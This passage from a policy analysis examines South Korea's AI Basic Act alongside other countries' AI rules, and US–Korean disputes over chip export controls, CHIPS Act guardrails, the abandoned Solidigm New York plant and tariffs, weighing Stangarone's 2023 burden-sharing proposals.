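- Providers of "high-impact" AI, used for example in health care, lending or hiring, must manage its risks, be able to explain its results and provide for human supervision.
- Developers of the largest models have extra safety duties. The main threshold is 10^26 operations of computing in training.
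- Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in South Korea.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. That is a small sum for a large American company, and the work of complying is a bigger burden. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, advises companies to assess their position before they launch a product in South Korea.

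The EU's law has much larger fines and a lower threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models, 10^25 operations. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be above the European threshold and below the Korean one. The EU has also postponed its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Haggard and McKinney (2026), in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*, attribute the delay to standards and compliance tools that were not ready. Without them, companies could not yet reliably follow the law. This is perhaps the strongest argument for a pact. If the four parties want common tests, agreeing on them would be far easier before December 2027 than after.

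Japan's 2025 AI law relies on cooperation and has no fines. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. According to ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-Led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026), the White House used its March 2026 framework to ask Congress to support industry-led standards and not to create a new AI regulator. In June the administration issued an order on AI security and a national security memorandum. Klare (2026) reads these as a turn towards caution in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. But the order relies on voluntary arrangements, according to Haggard and McKinney, so it does little to create a mandatory test that Europe or South Korea could recognise.

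### What Washington might accept

The administration opposes global AI standards, though a State Department official saw some value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). A pact that committed the United States to rules like Europe's therefore looks hopeless for now. A narrower pact might be possible, in which companies and national laboratories write shared tests for a few specific dangers and each government decides what to do with the results.

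American companies might even push for the pact. At the G7 summit in June 2026, which South Korea's president also attended, heads of AI companies proposed a common framework for setting standards, under which they would share oversight with governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer provided that governments and civil society help write the standards and someone can enforce them. These conditions matter because companies that write their own tests have an obvious interest in passing them.

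Washington would gain easier access for American products. In its 2026 report on trade barriers, the US Trade Representative complained that South Korea kept American firms out of AI infrastructure contracts and made its security certification hard for them to obtain. A Korean official told Asia Business Daily's *[Reporter’s Notebook] What the US Overlooks While Criticizing Korea’s Digital Barriers* that special circumstances explained why one tender for AI processors and cloud services was open only to Korean companies. A pact could help with the certification but not the tender, because a government can choose to buy from its own companies whatever the standard.

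South Korea also has other partners. *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules* (Jhoo, 2026) reports that on 11 June 2026 its standards agency signed a memorandum with its counterparts in Singapore, Britain, Australia and Canada to gain more say over international AI rules. The United States was not among them. A group of this size can probably agree more easily than one that includes the United States and the European Union, but companies outside these five countries make most of the leading models.

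In *AI Standard Choices Under Geopolitical Competition*, Yea builds a mathematical model of a country choosing between American and Chinese AI standards. Yea works at KIEP, the South Korean institute that funds KEI. In the model, the choice depends mainly on network effects (a standard becomes more useful as more people adopt it), competition and the role of domestic platforms. If that is right, a pact that already included Japan and Europe would attract Seoul much more than another bilateral memorandum. However, South Korea has strong platforms, such as Naver and Kakao, whose interests could weigh against joining.

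None of this would have preserved Samsung's access to Mythos in June, because governments use standards to help decide whether a product may enter a country, but export controls to decide whether it may leave one. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that countries like South Korea need enough choice and bargaining power to stop dependence from turning into "subordination". For Seoul, the most valuable clause in an AI pact might therefore be a promise of notice before the next shutdown rather than a standard, though Washington would probably be reluctant to give one.

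## How the costs of securing chips should be shared

Most of Stangarone's 2023 brief is about burden-sharing, meaning how allies divide the costs of a common aim, although he does not use the term. Stangarone argues roughly as follows:

1. Washington wants to stay ahead of China in chips, so it restricts what China can buy and subsidises factories at home.
2. Both policies need outside help, from allied governments on the controls and from foreign companies on the factories.
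3. Both also impose costs on South Korea, through its companies' plants in China and the conditions on the subsidies.
4. A strategy that is to last must therefore strengthen the supply chain in both countries.

The last step of the argument is the weakest, because Stangarone never explains what Seoul would do if the costs became too high. South Korea relies on the United States for its defence and on American tools to make its main export, so it may accept even high costs.

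He also treats factories in the two countries as complementary, but to some extent they compete. South Korea's parliament had just passed tax breaks of 15% for large companies that build plants at home, and Samsung planned to spend $228 billion on five Korean fabs by 2042. Samsung was also considering spending another $200 billion on eleven plants in the United States, but it can't build all of these at once.

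### The October 2022 controls

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to send American chipmaking tools to advanced fabs in China. Memory fabs counted as advanced if they made DRAM of 18 nanometres or less, or NAND with at least 128 layers of storage cells. The rules also restricted maintenance, which a fab needs constantly. KLA, an American toolmaker that supplies SK Hynix, quickly stopped sales and service to advanced fabs in China, according to The Diplomat's *US Policy Shift Complicates South Korean Semiconductor Operations in China*.

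Companies could not rely much on the one-year waiver for the Korean plants, because they plan fabs years ahead. In late September 2023, weeks before the waiver expired, the Korea Economic Institute pointed out that Washington had not yet announced a renewal. The companies had only an official's remark in June that the Commerce Department "intended" to extend it.

Commerce then gave the plants Validated End-User (VEU) status, which spared them a separate licence for each shipment.

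### How much a subsidised company may grow in China

The CHIPS Act's disclosure and profit-sharing conditions could make a company reveal some secrets and give up some income. The Act's guardrails also limit the company's growth in China for ten years, which for Samsung and SK Hynix means until late 2034. A company that breaks these limits may have to repay its whole subsidy, which for Samsung is about $4.75 billion.

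Commerce's first draft also set a $100,000 limit on spending to expand production in China, a small sum in an industry where one machine can cost millions. The final rule of September 2023 dropped this figure and let Commerce set a suitable threshold for each company. It measured capacity in wafers (silicon discs) per year instead of per month, so one busy month would not put a company in breach.

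The main limit on growth is 5% over the whole ten years. A plant making 100,000 wafers a month, or 1.2 million a year, may grow to 1.26 million a year, an average of 105,000 a month. If the 5% applied afresh each year, the plant could reach about 163,000 a month by the end.

Only growth from new cleanrooms, production lines or other physical space counts towards the limit. A company can still replace old machines, run its existing lines more efficiently and put more memory on each wafer. According to The Diplomat, Samsung was upgrading its Xi'an plant from 128-layer to 286-layer NAND. If storage rises in proportion to the number of layers, which is only roughly true, the same 100,000 wafers would hold about 2.2 times as much data.

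So the guardrails are less strict than the 5% suggests if the company can get the tools for the upgrade, which depends on export controls.

### HBM and the end of VEU status

In September 2024 Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, urged the Korean HBM makers to use their ability "for our own and our allies' needs", according to Asia Business Daily's *US Urges South Korea to Develop HBM for US Alliance*. That December, Washington restricted sales of HBM to China. The restriction covers HBM made in South Korea because the Korean companies use American technology to make it. Until then the worry had mostly been about plants in China, but the new rule also limited whom Korean companies could supply from South Korea.

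In August 2025 Commerce announced the end of validated end-user (VEU) status for the Korean plants, formalised in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025). Since the start of 2026 the plants have depended on annual licences, which TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Escape Worst-Case as China VEU Ends* (2025) described as a relief compared with losing access altogether.

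The licences limit quantities and exclude equipment for expanding a plant or upgrading its technology, according to *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026). A plant can therefore keep running while its products slowly become outdated.

The Commerce Department called the old arrangement a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage. The Diplomat objected that no American chipmaker still had a fab in China. That is true, but Micron competes with Samsung and SK Hynix everywhere else, and cheap memory from their Chinese plants presumably hurts it.

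The article's better objection is that blocking upgrades helps Chinese rivals. It put YMTC's share of NAND production at 8% in 2025 and said the company planned to reach 15% in 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, YMTC had 13% of NAND revenue, close to that target. But the annual licences were less than a year old by then, and YMTC had planned to expand anyway, so the licences can explain only a small part of its growth.

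### The New York factory

In 2023 Stangarone wanted Congress to examine whether the subsidy conditions could discourage investment in the United States. The conditions did not stop Samsung or SK Hynix from signing, and export controls may have done more damage.

Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, and perhaps $100 billion over time. It wanted to pay for them partly by making more NAND in Dalian, where SK Hynix has an empty cleanroom, but it needed American tools to do so. Its executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August 2026, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seemed keen, but Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler did not want more American tools used to expand or upgrade plants in China. The Treasury,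 which would have had to waive separate limits on investment there, waited for Commerce to decide.

Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reported that Solidigm dropped the New York plan in early December while the licences were still pending. The governor's spokesperson confirmed the decision and blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path".

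This is the best evidence so far that the two halves of American policy interfere with each other. James Jungbok Lee (2026) had made that argument about the same project two days earlier in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*. But one of Reuters' sources said that a slowdown in the NAND market also contributed. NAND prices fell in November, and TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027. Solidigm had already shelved its planned share listing in October. A company with commercial doubts about a $45 billion project might well prefer to blame a licence.

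It was also Solidigm that made the New York plants conditional on Dalian. Kessler could reasonably reply that the controls exist to stop this sort of expansion in China, and that they would soon have little effect if any company could get an exemption by building a factory in New York.

### Tariffs and the $350 billion pledge

In 2025 the Trump administration set a 25% tariff on South Korean goods, then agreed to lower it to 15% in return for Seoul's pledge to invest $350 billion in the United States, including $150 billion in shipbuilding. *Invested Allies* (2026), a report from the Washington security think tank CNAS, says the two sides are to announce all the investments before Trump leaves office in January 2029, but South Korea need not pay out more than $20 billion in any year. At that rate, even the $200 billion not meant for shipbuilding would take ten years to pay out. South Korea's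 parliament passed the necessary law in March 2026.

Seoul also got an assurance that its chips would receive terms "no less favourable" than those for competitors with a comparable volume of chip trade, which in practice means Taiwan. Stan (2026) points out in *South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows* that this promises parity rather than exemption, so Washington can still put tariffs on South Korea's chips if it puts them on everyone's.

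Even parity is hard to define, because Korea could get exactly the same terms as Taiwan and still pay much more. Under a January 2026 deal, Taiwanese chipmakers that expand in the United States can import up to two and a half times their new American capacity without extra tariffs, according to *When the chips are down* (Teo, 2026). A company adding 20,000 wafers a month could import 50,000. The same formula might do little for SK Hynix, whose $4 billion plant in Indiana will package HBM rather than make wafers. Samsung, which is spending $37 billion on a Texas plant, would do better, but that plant is for contract manufacturing, and the chips most at risk from a tariff are memory.

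So far the chip tariffs have mostly been threats. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow set of advanced chips not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. Financial News (2026) reported that South Korea's trade minister said the tariff would have little effect on Samsung and SK Hynix because it focused on two types of chip from Nvidia and AMD. Two days after the order, Lutnick said that memory makers could build in America or pay a 100% tariff. By September he was promising a "targeted" policy that spared companies producing in the United States, according to Yonhap's *Lutnick* (2026). In December Trump spoke of tariffs of up to 300% for some industries.

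Stangarone told Teo, in response to Lutnick's January threat, that he thought the administration was using tariffs as leverage to get more chip factories and that the tariffs would raise costs for American buyers. South Korea had its own leverage in HBM, since SK Hynix had already sold its whole capacity for the year. Stangarone said that Seoul had negotiated a deal, so "it should hold firm to its position" and expect Washington to honour the deal.

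This was sensible advice in January. When a product has sold out, buyers have to pay most of a tariff. South Korea exported $13.8 billion of chips directly to the United States in 2025, so a 25% tariff would have cost about $3.5 billion if trade had stayed the same, and American data centre companies would probably have paid most of it. The United States also seems not to have imposed the threatened 100% tariff on memory so far.

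But the leverage depends on scarcity, and it is already weaker in NAND. If TrendForce is right about 2027, Korean companies will have to bear more of any tariff. Castro and Kim (2026) write in *What China's HBM Catch-Up Should Teach Korea* that CXMT is catching up in HBM faster than many in Seoul expected.

Honouring the deal would also give Seoul less than Stangarone's remark suggests. The 15% ceiling lost its effect when the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs behind it, as Brookings' *Can America and South Korea strengthen ties amid economic frictions* explains. Washington then imposed new duties under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices, with a lower ceiling of 12.5% for South Korea, but a second Section 301 investigation could add more. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the US Trade Representative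 (USTR) proposed considering additional duties of up to 25%, subject to exemptions and existing commitments. One of its reasons was that two Korean companies hold over 70% of the DRAM market, the kind of dominance Stangarone saw as a source of leverage.

### What became of his proposals

Stangarone made three suggestions to Congress in 2023. The first was to pass the Partner with Korea Act, which would provide up to 15,000 visas a year for Korean professionals, so that Samsung and SK Hynix could bring in skilled staff while Americans trained. The bill died at the end of 2024. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025, but it does not seem to have passed.

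He was right about the problem. In September 2025 immigration officers raided a Hyundai–LG battery plant in Georgia and detained about 300 Korean workers, and several Korean companies then paused or delayed investments. Washington responded by opening a desk at its Seoul embassy to help companies with business travel and visas. Experts whom CNAS asked about the desk in 2026 welcomed it but thought it was too early to judge. The Act would not have solved everything either, because its visas are for jobs that normally require a degree and many of the workers in Georgia were technicians installing equipment.

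His second suggestion was to hold hearings on whether export controls and subsidy terms harm America's partners. Congress has discussed the controls many times since, but members have mostly complained that the controls let too much through. Any hearing on the harm to partners has had little effect on policy, as Commerce later tightened the rules for the Korean plants.

The third, more attention to US investment in South Korea, has fared worst. In New York in September 2026, President Lee Jae Myung appealed for such investment and promised to double South Korea's chip capacity within five years (Yonhap, *Lee pledges to double chip output in 5 yrs*, 2026). Two months later the USTR treated the expansion as an offence, singling out a planned cluster in the southwest for which Samsung and SK Hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won, or about $300 billion (Faisal, *South Korea Pushes Back as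 US Threatens 25% Tariffs Over Chip Buildout*, 2026). Lee replied that the world had a shortage of chips, not a glut.

For now, Stangarone has the better case on DRAM. The USTR's worry is more reasonable over a longer period, because memory makers tend to build too much during booms. Still, a government that threatens tariffs over new Korean fabs is clearly not pursuing his strategy of strengthening both countries.

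### Who should adjust

ITIF's *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* puts more of the work on Seoul. It recommends that South Korea buy fewer raw materials from China, rely less on selling chips there, and align its export controls with Washington's. Seoul should keep exporting to China but ban transfers of technology with military uses. In return, ITIF wants a "chips-for-trade" arrangement that protects South Korea from blanket tariffs.

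Stangarone also expects allies to enforce controls, so the dispute is mainly about who pays for the change. According to ITIF, South Korea sold $46.6 billion of chips to China in 2024 and $10.7 billion to the United States. If it lost a tenth of its sales to China, its sales to the United States would have to rise by about 44% to make up the loss.

ITIF is probably right that the Chinese business will shrink anyway, given how fast CXMT and YMTC are growing. It is harder to believe that Seoul would get the tariff relief in ITIF's proposed bargain. South Korea joined Pax Silica at the start and pledged $350 billion, and the USTR still proposed new duties. This isn't a complete test, because Seoul has not fully aligned its controls, but it gives Seoul little reason to make costly concessions before it gets relief.

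CNAS would prefer that companies sustain the cooperation while the governments disagree. It notes that many official dialogues faded after a few meetings, and thinks private trade and investment could outlast changes of government. Stangarone put more faith in dialogue, but the SCCD's limited results support CNAS's view.

The New York project had a willing company and a great deal of money behind it, but it still depended on a Commerce licence. CNAS recommends faster licensing for priority projects, clear tariffs and better visas. These are all jobs for government, and they are close to what Stangarone wanted. A faster decision would have meant fewer meetings for Solidigm, but it would not have saved the plants if Kessler's answer was no.

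A sharper difference concerns Micron, the only large American memory chip maker. CNAS supports more Korean production in the United States but warns against deepening American dependence on a few suppliers, and notes that Washington wants to build up its own memory makers. Stangarone's brief does not address this conflict of interest, which matters because a policy that is good for Samsung and SK Hynix may be bad for Micron.

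Sojun Park, a researcher at MIT, takes the position closest to Stangarone's in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (2026). Park argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allies, because it cannot slow China much without the allies that make memory and chipmaking tools. Japan restricted its own tool exports in 2023 at Washington's urging, despite fears of Chinese retaliation and lost sales. Allies will therefore sometimes accept the costs without an obvious offset, but Park's concern is whether they will keep doing so.

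Stangarone asked for controls "flexible enough" to spare partners' businesses. With an offset, Washington could keep a strict control and compensate the companies that lose money. If Kessler is right that new tools in Dalian would damage American security, compensation is better, because flexibility would weaken the control. If the risk is small, a licence is far cheaper than compensation. Flexibility worked for several years through the waivers and VEU status, but Washington can withdraw it.

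Offsets have hardly been tried. The closest example is the CHIPS Act funding, but Samsung has to spend its $4.75 billion in Texas and had to accept limits on its growth in China to get the money.
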